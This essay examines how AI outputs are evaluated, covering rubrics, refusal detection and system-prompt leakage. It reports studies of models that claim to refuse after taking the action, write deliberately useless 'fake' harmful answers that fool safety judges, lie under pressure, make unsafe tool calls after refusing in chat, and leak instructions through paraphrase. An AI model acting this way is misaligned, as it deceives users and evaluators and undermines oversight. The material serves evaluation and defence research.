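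The `get_annotation` test failed good patches because its author had one solution in mind. Tests of prose also fail good answers for this reason. Better paraphrase recognition would not be enough to prevent it, because two good answers can mean different things.

In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) use the question "What is a date?", where "date" may mean a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. They count an answer as adequate if it suits any plausible reading of the question. Under this definition, a model's answers may all be adequate even if each gives a different meaning, and a model that repeats the same answer may be repeating nonsense.

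To estimate how likely a model is to answer adequately, they take several answers to the same prompt, judge each one separately, and calculate the fraction judged adequate:

estimated probability of an adequate answer = number judged adequate / number sampled

With ten samples per prompt, the fraction of answers judged adequate was a better predictor of whether the model's main answer was correct than a measure of how much the answers varied in meaning. The experiments used OPT models, which are now old, but the point about the question doesn't depend on them. Counting adequate answers is simple, but deciding whether each one is adequate is hard, and Ilia and Aziz left that decision to another language model.

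Many clear requests have more than one good answer. If a customer asks the shop for a birthday present under 50 euros for a ten-year-old, a kite and a chess set may both be good suggestions. A reference answer that names the kite is useless for judging the chess set. A rule can check the price of either if the product is in the shop's catalogue, but the price doesn't show whether this child would like it.

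### What a rubric does

Experts can describe what a good answer must achieve without choosing the answer. They write a rubric, a list of separate criteria, usually with weights. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research everyday and professional questions, has 4,014 criteria, an average of 19.8 per task. Experts marked each criterion as objective or subjective, and as something the user requested or could reasonably expect. For recommendations, the criteria cover how well the answer compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints, so different recommendations can pass.

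For the customer with the rejected card, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names a way for this customer to pay today | 5 |
| Gives the deadline for delivery on Friday | 3 |
| Describes the outage accurately | 2 |
| Claims an action that nobody took | −5 |

We score a reply by adding the weights of the criteria that apply and dividing by 10, the sum of the positive weights. The reply about bank transfers scores 8/10, losing two points for claiming that no cards work. The raters' favourite, which invents an order, scores −5/10. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, also uses negative weights for undesirable content.

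The addition follows a deterministic rule, but deciding which criteria apply does not. For the first criterion, the evaluator must recognise that "settle it straight from your bank account" means a bank transfer and know that transfers work today. The rubric replaces one broad judgement about meaning with four narrower ones. This makes it easier to see why two people disagree about a score, but each criterion can still have the same two gaps.

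Writing the criteria also takes judgement. For *ProfBench* (2025), experts spent about 10 to 20 hours on each task and wrote criteria for professional work in their own fields. Reviewers still marked 41.4 per cent of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In PRBench, independent experts agreed that 93.9 per cent of the criteria were valid, but this figure does not measure how often experts agree that a particular answer meets them.

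HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has data on that second question. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a response met one criterion, and most cases were judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

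The physicians agreed in the other 77.5 per cent of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people who did so at random, at the same rate, would agree in about 65 per cent of cases. HealthBench's own analysis found 55 to 75 per cent agreement between physicians, apparently using a different calculation.

Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their marks. Differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent came from the particular case or from chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This fits the idea of an evidence gap, since two physicians may fill in a missing fact about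 the patient differently. However, missing information accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

### Whether quality is only preference

If trained physicians disagree this often when applying a written criterion, perhaps there is no fact about whether an answer is good. On this view, calling an answer good only means that somebody likes it, so a test author might as well collect votes.

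The METR results give this view some support. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged, but they rated about 85 per cent of those patches as at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about finishing touches, and maintainers can disagree about those while agreeing that a patch which doesn't solve the problem is bad.

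Borgohain and Mariathas similarly conclude that physicians agree on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Their figures support agreement on good answers better than agreement on bad ones. Disagreement was 1.9 per cent where nearly all marks were favourable, but 38.5 per cent in the lowest group, which included every response with fewer than half its marks favourable. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because marks that are nearly all favourable leave little room for disagreement.

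Looking at what people need answers the objection better. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write software documentation, gives its highest priority only to defects that would block a document on their own. These include misstating what the product does, inventing a command and telling the reader to do something destructive. Preferences about style and exact wording don't qualify. A reader can't install a program with a command that doesn't exist, whatever style they prefer.

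The raters who preferred the apologetic reply did not know that the order was invented. A customer who needs a parcel by Friday has a reason to reject that reply, however much they like the apology. Preference can therefore decide between two answers that both meet the customer's need, but not whether an answer meets it.

A rule can detect an invented command by looking it up in the program, but usually can't detect a false description of what a real command does, because that requires interpreting the answer.

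## Whether a refusal is sincere

The customer who asked the online shop for 350 euros got the reply, "I can't issue that refund." Most people would call this a refusal, but that can mean at least five things:

- The reply contains refusal wording, such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry".
- The customer did not get the help they asked for.
- The assistant took no forbidden action, such as calling the refund tool.
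- The reason that the assistant gave is true.
- The assistant would hold to the refusal in like cases.

A refusal is sincere if the reason given is true and the assistant would hold to the refusal. The first condition depends on how the shop's systems work and the second on other conversations, so the record of this conversation may contain neither fact. A rule can search the reply for particular words and the log for calls to a particular tool, but deciding whether the customer got help may take interpretation, since help can consist of text.

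### Sincerity without beliefs

In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle gave acts such as asserting and promising a sincerity condition, the state of mind the speaker expresses. Someone who sincerely asserts something believes it, and someone who sincerely promises something intends to do it. A refusal with a reason resembles both acts, because the reason is an assertion and declining expresses an intention not to do what was asked.

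We can judge whether a language model's refusal is sincere without deciding whether the model has beliefs or intentions. We can check whether the stated reason is true instead of whether the model believes it, and how the model behaves in other cases instead of what it intends. A refusal that gives reason *R* is sincere if *R* is true and the model also refuses in other cases where *R* applies just as much.

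This definition is stricter than Searle's about honest mistakes. A shop clerk who misread the manual and says the till won't pay out more than 200 euros is wrong but sincere, whereas an assistant that made the same mistake would fail our test. Both misinform the customer, but a test author who wants to separate lies from mistakes needs some substitute for belief.

A system can also refuse openly without giving a reason. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to make clear when it isn't helping, but doesn't require it to explain why. It also treats a deliberately weakened answer, passed off as a full one, as a form of dishonesty. If a refusal gives no reason, its sincerity depends only on whether the system would hold to it.

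### Five hard cases

Suppose that some customers of the shop ask for a large refund, and others ask for the secret code with which managers approve one.

| What happens | Refusal wording | No help given | No forbidden tool call | Stated reason true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share the code. It's 4471." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "I can't issue that refund," while the log shows that the assistant issued it | Yes | No | No | No |
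| "I can't. My refund tool stops at 200 euros." (It has no limit.) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The software crashes and the reply is empty | No | Yes | Yes | None given |
| "The code is 0000." (The assistant made this up.) | No | Yes | Yes | None given |

A keyword rule would pass the first two replies as refusals, although both customers got what they wanted. A rule that checks for tool calls would catch the second reply but miss the first, where the assistant disclosed the code in text.

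The third reply passes every check on wording, help and action. The assistant might give every customer the same reply, so consistency alone doesn't make a refusal sincere. Neither does a true reason, since an assistant can cite a real company rule to one customer and ignore it for the next.

The crash and the invented code are different events, even though they have the same entries in the table. Nobody declined anything in the crash, so the question of sincerity doesn't arise. The invented code may be a covert refusal, in which the assistant withholds the real code while seeming to comply, or an ordinary error by an assistant that never had the code.

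### Two refund tools behind one reply

Assistants at two shops might both answer a request for a 350-euro refund with "I can't issue that refund." The first shop's refund tool rejects any amount above 200 euros. The second shop's tool would pay the 350 euros at once, and the only obstacle is a system instruction that requires a manager's approval. Neither assistant calls the tool, so the two records are identical. If "can't" means that the assistant has no means of paying, the reply is true in the first shop and false in the second, so an evaluator can't determine from the record alone whether it is true.

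But "I can't" often means "I'm not allowed to", and in that sense the reply is true in both shops, and the record contains the instruction that makes it true. The evaluator still has to interpret which claim the assistant made. The explanation that "someone senior" must sign off suggests that it meant permission. If it meant ability instead, the record could also lack the evidence needed to check the claim.

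Adding the tool's limit to the log would show whether the assistant could have issued the refund. It wouldn't show what the assistant will do an hour later, when another customer asks for the same refund more insistently. The assistants at two shops can respond differently to that customer even if they have the same tool, the same instruction and the same record of today's conversation.

### Keyword lists

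Researchers still detect refusals by searching for phrases. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) labelled thousands of replies this way in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a study of how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. Their list includes "I'm sorry", "cannot" and "unable", but also "don't" and "do not", so it would wrongly label "I've refunded the 350 euros. Write to us if you don't see it by Friday" as a refusal.

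They also count any reply that is a substring of the prompt as a refusal, which presumably catches models that only repeat part of the question. An empty string is a substring of every text, so if the software applies this rule literally, a crash with no output also counts as a refusal.

Such lists also miss refusals. When asked for an e-mail promoting a pyramid scheme, one model described the request, called it "disallowed content" and wrote no e-mail, but it used none of the listed phrases. Simhi and colleagues checked 900 labels by hand and found only 6.5 per cent wrong on average. That figure also covers their labels for false answers and flattery, so the error rate for refusals alone could be higher or lower. Keywords may work well enough on prompts that nearly always draw either a flat refusal or a plain answer.

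Deterministic evaluators do much worse on hedged replies. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. XSTest's string-match evaluator looks for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI". *PL-Guard* describes this kind of evaluator as deterministic and cheap to run but brittle, because it can count caveats and hedged answers as partial refusals.

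Chatterji and colleagues scored the same saved replies with a pattern of this kind and with a model judge. For a model with a written safety policy in its prompt, the pattern labelled 98.8 per cent of the replies to safe prompts (247 replies) as refusals or needless restrictions, while the judge labelled 33.2 per cent (83 replies) that way. They say that the judge's labels are also only estimates, but the two evaluators disagree on at least 164 replies, and at least one of them must be wrong about each of those.

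The choice of evaluator can also change whether a safeguard seems to work. One safeguard had the model review each of its own replies and revise it accordingly. Measured with the pattern, harmful help barely fell, from 41.5 to 38.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts, but measured with the judge it fell from 22.0 to 6.0 per cent.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Even a perfect detector of refusal wording would miss an assistant that declines to make a payment and then makes it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that models declined requests in words after they had already issued the call to retrieve the material. A written refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model withheld the call.

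*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks both what an agent does and what it says. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change gives it a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or two sources that contradict each other. If the task involves a critical action, such as sending an e-mail or making a transfer, a deterministic rule searches the log for that action. A model judge then decides whether the final reply declines or asks for clarification. The agent passes the second version only if it withholds the action and says that it is stopping. Tasks that only ask for information have no critical action, so the judge alone decides those.

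Over 17 models, the runs in which the agent should have stopped came out as follows:

| | Reply declines | Reply does not decline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent held back | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Agent went ahead | 2.6% | 19.7% |

With only the judge, Liu and colleagues would have passed 115 runs (2.6 per cent) in which the agent went ahead and then claimed to have refused. The combined check rejected 98 of these, and the other 17 were information tasks. With only the tool-call rule, they would have passed agents that stopped without telling the user anything. False claims of refusal were rare overall, but GPT-5.1 made them in 10.1 per cent of its runs on tasks that change something.

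Checking the final database would not replace searching the log for tool calls. In one scenario, three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. The account balance was the same as if the models had refused, but the log contains the attempts.

Neither check establishes that the reason in the reply is true. The design would make this easier to check than usual, because the researchers planted the reason to stop and know what it is.

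### The same request with tools available

An agent may also refuse in one conversation and act in another. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, presented the same harmful requests to five models as plain chat and again with tools available. They then took the requests that a model had refused in chat and calculated how often the matched run with tools went wrong:

conditioned divergence = refused requests with an unsafe tool call in the matched run / all requests refused in chat

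Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those, a divergence of 52 per cent. The other models ranged from 10 to 29 per cent. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, is less reassuring because that model called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

This is fairly direct evidence about whether models hold to a refusal. If a model declines because a request is harmful, that reason applies at least as much when it can carry the request out. But the two prompts weren't identical, since the versions with tools asked the model to use them. The five models are also moderately sized open models, several of them old, so the rates may not carry over to current leading systems.

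Gupta and colleagues scored the tool calls with 20 fixed rules and the chat replies with a model judge. They told the judge to count an empty reply as a non-refusal and help that came with a disclaimer as compliance. They had to settle these two hard cases by definition before they could score the replies.

### Agents that do nothing

How an evaluator treats empty replies can greatly affect a score. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. For these tasks, the correct final state is the original database.

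Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. The empty agent took no forbidden action, so the check correctly found the database in the expected state. But the agent hadn't looked up a ticket or read a rule, and a real customer would have received no answer.

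A simple remedy is to pair each request that the agent should refuse with a similar one that it should grant. In AgentAbstain, an agent passes a pair only by getting both versions right, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs to test a retail agent against manipulative customers. In one case, the customer wants a refund on a new gift card sent to an outside e-mail address, without the approval the shop's policy requires. In the matched case, the customer wants the refund on a gift card already in the account, which the policy allows. *TACT-Bench* gives credit for an explicit, safe refusal in proportion to the agent's success on the matched permitted requests.

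Pairs also provide some evidence about why an agent refused. If the agent says it needs an approval, we can supply one and see whether it issues the refund. If it still refuses, the missing approval was probably not what stopped it.

### Compliance that only looks real

A model can also withhold help without any refusal wording, as in the case of the invented code. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines how this affects safety tests. These tests often send a model harmful requests and use a model judge to decide whether the answers are harmful. If the tested model gives a convincing but useless answer, the judge may record a successful attack even though the model withheld help.

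In the first of the study's two parts, more than 80 models received harmful requests and had to state, before answering, whether they would refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer. Many chose to fake, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. A model that can't answer and one that deliberately spoils its answer may write the same text, and the stated choice makes it possible to distinguish them. But the prompt offered faking as an option to every model, so the results don't show how often models would fake unprompted.

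In the second part, the researchers instructed the models to write fakes and gave the responses that weren't refusals to eight established judges. The judges scored fakes as harmful more often when more capable models wrote them, but even models well below the leading ones fooled them consistently. Fakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled all eight, including two designed to distinguish compliance from accuracy. The original Llama Guard did best, but it is also known to miss a great deal of truly harmful content, so its result may not reflect any skill at spotting fakes.

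A reported rate of successful attacks may include an unknown number of fake answers. A judge with enough expertise might find their errors, but would still have to determine whether the errors were deliberate.

The researchers did better with evidence from outside the answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numerical activity inside a model as it writes. On three open models, it flagged over 99 per cent of the fakes and fewer than 5 per cent of ordinary harmless answers. A probe could score this well by detecting the harmful subject instead of the deceit, so they also tested it on arithmetic problems reworded to sound harmful, where they could check the answers. It still worked well on larger models but poorly on most smaller ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

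### Whether sincerity is only a pattern of behaviour

One might object that if sincerity is defined as true reasons and consistent conduct, a tester can observe it by running the system many times. The evaluator's limit would then come from having the record of only one conversation, not from relying on rules.

This is largely right, and *The MASK Benchmark* shows how much it allows. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wanted to distinguish lying from being wrong. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. For each of some 1,500 examples, they proceed in three steps:

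1. They give the model a prompt that creates pressure to state something false, and then ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
2. A model judge converts each response into a definite value, such as "yes" or "11.4 per cent", or records that it contains none.
3. A program compares the value stated under pressure with the value stated without it.

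A mismatch counts as a lie. Across ten of the models tested, all now old, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2.

The shop could use the same design by having a developer ask the assistant, in several neutral ways, how large a refund its tool accepts. If the assistant tells the developer there is no limit but tells customers that the tool stops at 200 euros, its statements conflict. The neutral answers provide the missing substitute for the assistant's belief, because a misinformed assistant would give the developer and customers the same wrong limit.

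Sometimes the neutral questions are unnecessary. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a group of MASK examples that put the true facts in the system prompt and encourage the model to tell the user something different. If the shop's instructions said, "The tool has no limit, but tell customers it stops at 200," the record of a single run would contain the contradiction.

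Several questions remain open even after many runs. MASK's comparison is deterministic, but it depends on a judge's reading of free text. On 150 examples, the final verdict matched the one based on human labels 86.4 per cent of the time. The benchmark covers explicit falsehoods but not misleading omissions, and it builds the intent to deceive into its scenarios instead of testing for it. An evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score under the main formula, which is 1 minus the rate of lying. A do-nothing agent has the same advantage. Ren and colleagues do, however, also report evasions separately.

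A model's conduct in one kind of case may also be a poor guide to its conduct in another. The strategic dishonesty study found no relationship between its rates of faking and MASK's rates of lying for the models that both had tested.

Someone must also decide which cases are alike. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal changes with the setting, and that much of the change appears as soon as the model is shown a tool, before anyone tells it to act. Earlier turns may matter too. Simhi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused some repeated questions in one conversation and answered them in another. This happened with 9.7 per cent of the repeated questions from one set of harmful prompts and 16.4 per cent from a second, though errors from their keyword matching could account for some of these cases. Whether a tester calls the difference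 in responses inconsistent can depend on whether they treat conversations with different histories as alike.

Once the tester has chosen the cases, the number of runs limits what they can conclude. If the assistant refuses in all of 20 independent runs, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, since a system with that rate would refuse 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To show by the same standard that the rate is at least 99 per cent, the tester would need about 300 consecutive refusals.

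If the assistant has the wrong limit for the refund tool, no number of conversations with it will reveal the real one. A developer could check the limit by sending the tool a test request for 350 euros.

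## Whether a paraphrase reveals the system instructions

When the shop's assistant explained why it refused the 350-euro refund, it used almost none of the words in its system instruction, but the customer could still work out that refunds above about 200 euros need a manager's approval.

A customer who wanted to avoid dealing with a manager could use that knowledge to ask for 190 euros this week and 190 next week. This works just as well whether the assistant quoted the instruction or reworded it, but a test that looks only for the instruction's wording would miss the reworded version.

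### Five grades of disclosure

An assistant can reveal all or part of an instruction. In the table, recall is again the share of the reference's words that the reply repeats in the same order. The reference here is the ten-word instruction.

| Grade | What the assistant says | Exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | "Never offer refunds above 200 euros without a manager's approval." | Yes | 1.0 |
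| Near copy | "Never offer refunds over 200 euros without a manager's approval." | No | 0.9 |
| Paraphrase | "Anything beyond a couple of hundred needs someone senior to sign off." | No | 0.1 |
| Category only | "I have instructions about refunds, but I can't discuss them." | No | 0.1 |
| Inference from behaviour | "Done" to a customer who asks for 200 euros, and "I can't issue that refund" to one who asks for 201 | No | 0.0 |

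The paraphrase and the category-only reply get the same score, although only the paraphrase reveals the approximate amount and the need for approval. In the last row, neither reply mentions a limit, so the customers can work it out only by comparing what happened to them.

A translation also counts as a paraphrase. "Reembolsos acima de 200 euros precisam da aprovação de um gerente" gives a Portuguese speaker the whole rule, but its recall is only 0.2, which comes from the shared words "200 euros".

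*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the unauthorised reconstruction of system instructions from a model's outputs. The reconstruction may be verbatim, nearly verbatim or equivalent in meaning, and may draw on several replies. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbatim leakage from semantic leakage, which covers paraphrases and translations.

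### Exact matches and canaries

An exact-match rule catches only the first row of the table. Replacing "above" with "over" is enough to get past it.

A canary check also looks for an exact match, but with a string the developer planted. Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools for detecting attacks on language-model applications, put a random string in front of the system instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. Vigil's string has 16 characters and changes with every conversation, while Rebuff's has 8.

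Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested both canary checks on an assistant that answers questions about documents. They used 1,000 ordinary requests and 11,000 that they had confirmed would make the assistant disclose its instructions. They concluded that neither check, as implemented, detected the leaks effectively, and proposed improvements.

The design has a weak point, whatever caused the failures in that test. The canary string comes before the instructions, so a reply can copy every instruction and leave the string out. A paraphrase would rarely include it, so a missing canary is poor evidence that nothing leaked.

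### Measures that allow for rewording

Word overlap can catch near copies, but it needs a threshold. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as leaking if its recall of the protected text was at least 0.5. The shop assistant's paraphrase, with a recall of 0.1, would have counted as safe. A threshold low enough to catch it would probably also flag many harmless replies, because replies to harmless questions had an average recall of 0.18. This comparison is rough, since longer replies share more words with the protected text by chance.

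Recall against the whole system prompt also depends on the prompt's length. If the refund rule is one sentence in a prompt of 2,000 words, a reply that copies it word for word has a recall of only 0.005. To detect the leak of a single rule, a developer has to score each instruction separately.

Embedding similarity is less dependent on wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the instruction and the reply, then:

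similarity = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Nayan and colleagues scored the same outputs with several measures, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. They ran two automated attacks against four models. One of the defences removed any text in the outputs that overlapped with the system prompt.

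| Measure | No defence | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73–0.95 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.81–0.99 | 0.33–0.63 |

The filter stopped most of the leakage measured by exact match, but a good deal may have remained when measured by embedding similarity. A similarity of 0.63 does not mean that 63 per cent of the content leaked, and even unrelated system prompts may be somewhat similar. But the defence that Nayan and colleagues propose kept similarity at 0.25 or below in the same tests, so the filter's higher figures probably reflect some real disclosure. The researchers also caution that lower measured leakage doesn't prove no information got out.

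Embeddings capture the subject of a text better than its exact meaning. "Always offer refunds above 200 euros without a manager's approval" would probably score as very similar to the real instruction, although it means the opposite. The category-only reply could also score fairly high because it is about refunds and instructions.

Vigil uses embeddings differently, comparing the user's request with the reply on the assumption that a leak is less similar to the request than an ordinary answer is. In Gakh and Bahsi's test, scores for ordinary requests covered the whole scale, so no sensible threshold could separate them from attacks.

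Zhang and colleagues don't compare the instructions with a reply at all. Their method, LeakGauge, scores a request before the model has answered it:

1. The software adds a fixed sentence after the request: "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt."
2. It reads off how probable the model finds each piece of that sentence.
3. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a risk score between 0 and 1.

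The LeakGauge network was trained on requests for a verbatim copy and tested on requests for a reworded or translated one. It reached an average AUC of 0.939 across eleven models on instructions and attacks that were not in its training data. A version that used the opening words of the protected text instead of the fixed sentence reached 0.829, so the literal text was a weaker signal when the attacks asked for a rewording or translation.

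However, the correct labels in this test showed whether each request was an attack, not whether the reply disclosed anything. A model can refuse an attack without disclosing its instructions, or reveal a rule to someone who never asked for it, as the shop's assistant did when a customer wanted a refund.

### After deleting the forbidden phrases

A model judge can read the instruction and the reply and decide whether the reply restates the instruction. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a list of phrases, though it studied private facts, not system prompts. When one AI agent hands work to another, it often writes a summary, which might mention that an employee has an appointment with an immigration lawyer when the person arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy. The scoring problem is similar because the second agent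 can pass the fact on in any words.

Their first detector was a deterministic evaluator with a list of forbidden phrases and known alternatives for each scenario. It made no mistakes on 144 outputs from GPT-5-mini, but the researchers had used those outputs to write the lists. They then tried it on runs in which the private fact came with only a vague warning, such as "use discretion". It found leaks in 37 of 48 outputs from GPT-5-mini and 26 of 48 from DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the researchers checked by hand, they found 44 and 38.

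The second detector, a model judge, labelled each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, an inference about the category, or no disclosure. On 50 hand-checked outputs per model, it found 97.8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's leaks and 94.9 per cent of DeepSeek's, missing about one and two leaks respectively. More than 97 per cent of the leaks it reported were real. Wang and colleagues still treat neither detector as ground truth. In a few groups of outputs from another experiment, the judge counted fewer leaks than the phrase list did.

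A program deleted the listed phrases from every summary before the second agent read it. The phrase detector then found no leaks in 288 outputs from either model, while the judge flagged 31 outputs from GPT-5-mini and 39 from DeepSeek. Some of these were false alarms, because the judge tended to flag general mentions of a sensitive subject.

Two people from outside the team therefore read 130 of the outputs. Both flagged the same 10 (8 per cent) as leaks, and they disagreed about another 27. If those 27 were also leaks, the share would be 28 per cent.

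One output left out the phrase "lost their job" but told the reader not to share "employment status or related details". The reader learns that something about the person's employment is sensitive, but not what. This counts as a leak only if the test is meant to cover outputs that reveal just the category of the sensitive information, and a test author has to decide that before anyone can score the output.

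### The assistant that tries to be polite

Suppose another instruction tells the shop's assistant to be polite. A customer asks how it handles complaints, and it replies, "I always try to be polite." A model judge that compares the two texts could reasonably call the reply a paraphrase of the instruction. But nearly any shop's assistant would say this, even without an instruction to be polite, so the customer learns almost nothing about the system prompt.

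A reply reveals an instruction only to the extent that it would have been less likely under different instructions. Let *p* be the probability of the reply when the instruction is present, and *q* its probability when the instruction is absent. If a customer knows both, Bayes' rule says how far the reply should change their mind:

odds after the reply = odds before the reply × *p* / *q*

Suppose the customer already thinks it 80 per cent likely that the assistant has an instruction to be polite. If the reply has a probability of 0.90 with the instruction and 0.85 without it, seeing the reply raises the customer's estimate to only 81 per cent. Now suppose the customer thinks it 5 per cent likely that the assistant has a refund limit of about 200 euros. If the remark about "a couple of hundred" has a probability of 0.3 with the limit and 0.001 without it, the remark is 300 times as likely with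 the limit, and the customer's estimate rises from 5 to 94 per cent.

Even a verbatim match can have a ratio close to 1. The instructions in Gakh and Bahsi's test application begin "You are a helpful assistant", and an assistant with different instructions might describe itself in those words. A match on a canary has a very high ratio, because a model that has never received a random 16-character string is extremely unlikely to produce it.

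Deciding whether a reply states the refund rule takes only interpretation, because both texts are in the record. Whether the reply reveals the rule also depends on *q*, which the record of one conversation doesn't contain. Two shops could have the same instruction and the same conversation, yet one assistant would have made the remark anyway, because it learned in training that shops often handle refunds this way, while the other made it only because of the instruction. The records are identical, but only the second reply reveals anything about the system prompt, so the question has an evidence gap as well as an interpretation gap.

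### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a strict standard for keeping a secret. A system satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982. An assistant's replies vary by chance, so the condition has to apply to probabilities. For any two sets of instructions *s* and *s′*, any customer message *m* and any reply *y*:

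P(*y* | *s*, *m*) = P(*y* | *s′*, *m*)

We can't check this condition on a single run, because it compares runs under one set of instructions with runs under another. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of such conditions in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property, such as never calling the refund tool, is true or false of each run separately, and a system has it if every run does. A hyperproperty is true or false of a set of runs as a whole. Noninterference is a standard example. Each run may look harmless, and the leak appears only when someone compares them.

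An assistant that fully satisfied noninterference would be useless to the shop, because its instructions would never change anything it said. Once it obeys the refund limit, a customer who asks for 200 euros gets a different answer from one who asks for 201. The shop therefore has to decide which differences it will accept. It might let customers find out whether they can have a refund but not what the limit is, although enough refusals will eventually reveal the limit too.

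### Replies with and without the instruction

*PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a defence that turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its designers treat leakage as a matter of degree and model the outputs an assistant produces with and without its system prompt. They then look for deviations suggesting that information from the prompt has entered a reply. According to Nayan and colleagues, the defence replaces a flagged reply with one the model generates from a dummy prompt.

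A developer at the shop could test this by sending the same refund request 100 times with the refund instruction and 100 times without it, then counting the replies that mention a limit of about 200 euros. If the counts are 60 and 2, the instruction almost certainly made the difference. In the same test of the instruction to be polite, the counts of replies that mention politeness might be 91 and 88, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance.

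Removing the instruction tests whether replies reveal that there is a refund limit, and changing the limit from 200 to 500 euros tests whether they reveal the amount. If the shop also publishes the limit on its website and the assistant can read the page, its replies may mention 200 euros even after the developer removes the instruction. Those replies tell customers how refunds work in this shop without revealing anything further about the assistant's instructions.

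Comparing runs still requires interpretation, because someone has to recognise the limit in 200 differently worded replies. A test that uses only the probabilities of the replies avoids this, but it responds to any influence the system prompt has. For example, an instruction to answer in Portuguese changes nearly every word of every reply but reveals only the choice of language, which the customer can see anyway.

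### If the instructions are not a secret

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. It also advises them to keep passwords and other sensitive data out of the prompt, and to use other software to enforce limits on what users can do. One reason is that users can work out many of a system's restrictions from its behaviour, even if they never obtain the prompt's wording.

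For the shop, the question then becomes what a customer could do with the refund limit, rather than whether a reply revealed it. Suppose the refund tool adds up each customer's refunds and rejects any total above 200 euros unless a manager has approved it. The customer who planned to ask for 190 euros twice then gains nothing from knowing the limit. A developer can check that the tool enforces the limit by sending it two test requests, without interpreting any of the assistant's replies. The shop may want customers to know the rule, since someone who is owed 350 euros can then ask for a manager.

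Disclosure can't be made harmless for every instruction. A company may have spent months refining its system prompt and not want a competitor to reproduce it, even in other words. Or the prompt may tell the assistant not to mention a phone that the company will announce next month. A refund tool can't make that disclosure harmless, and if the assistant replies, "I can't talk about the new phone yet," it reveals the secret even though it disclosed only the category of what it can't discuss.

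## Whether a diagnosis is correct

The shop's assistant told a customer that checkout fails because the payment gateway's certificate has expired. A diagnosis is correct if it names the actual cause in enough detail for the decision that depends on it.

The customer only has to decide whether to try another card, so "the fault is on our side" would be enough. The engineer on duty has to know which certificate to replace. A manager who wants to prevent a repeat has to know why nobody renewed it, perhaps because the renewal program was using an old password. Doctors also need different levels of detail for different decisions. "Pneumonia" may be enough to admit a patient to hospital, but not to choose a drug, because penicillin doesn't work against Legionella, one of the bacteria that cause pneumonia.

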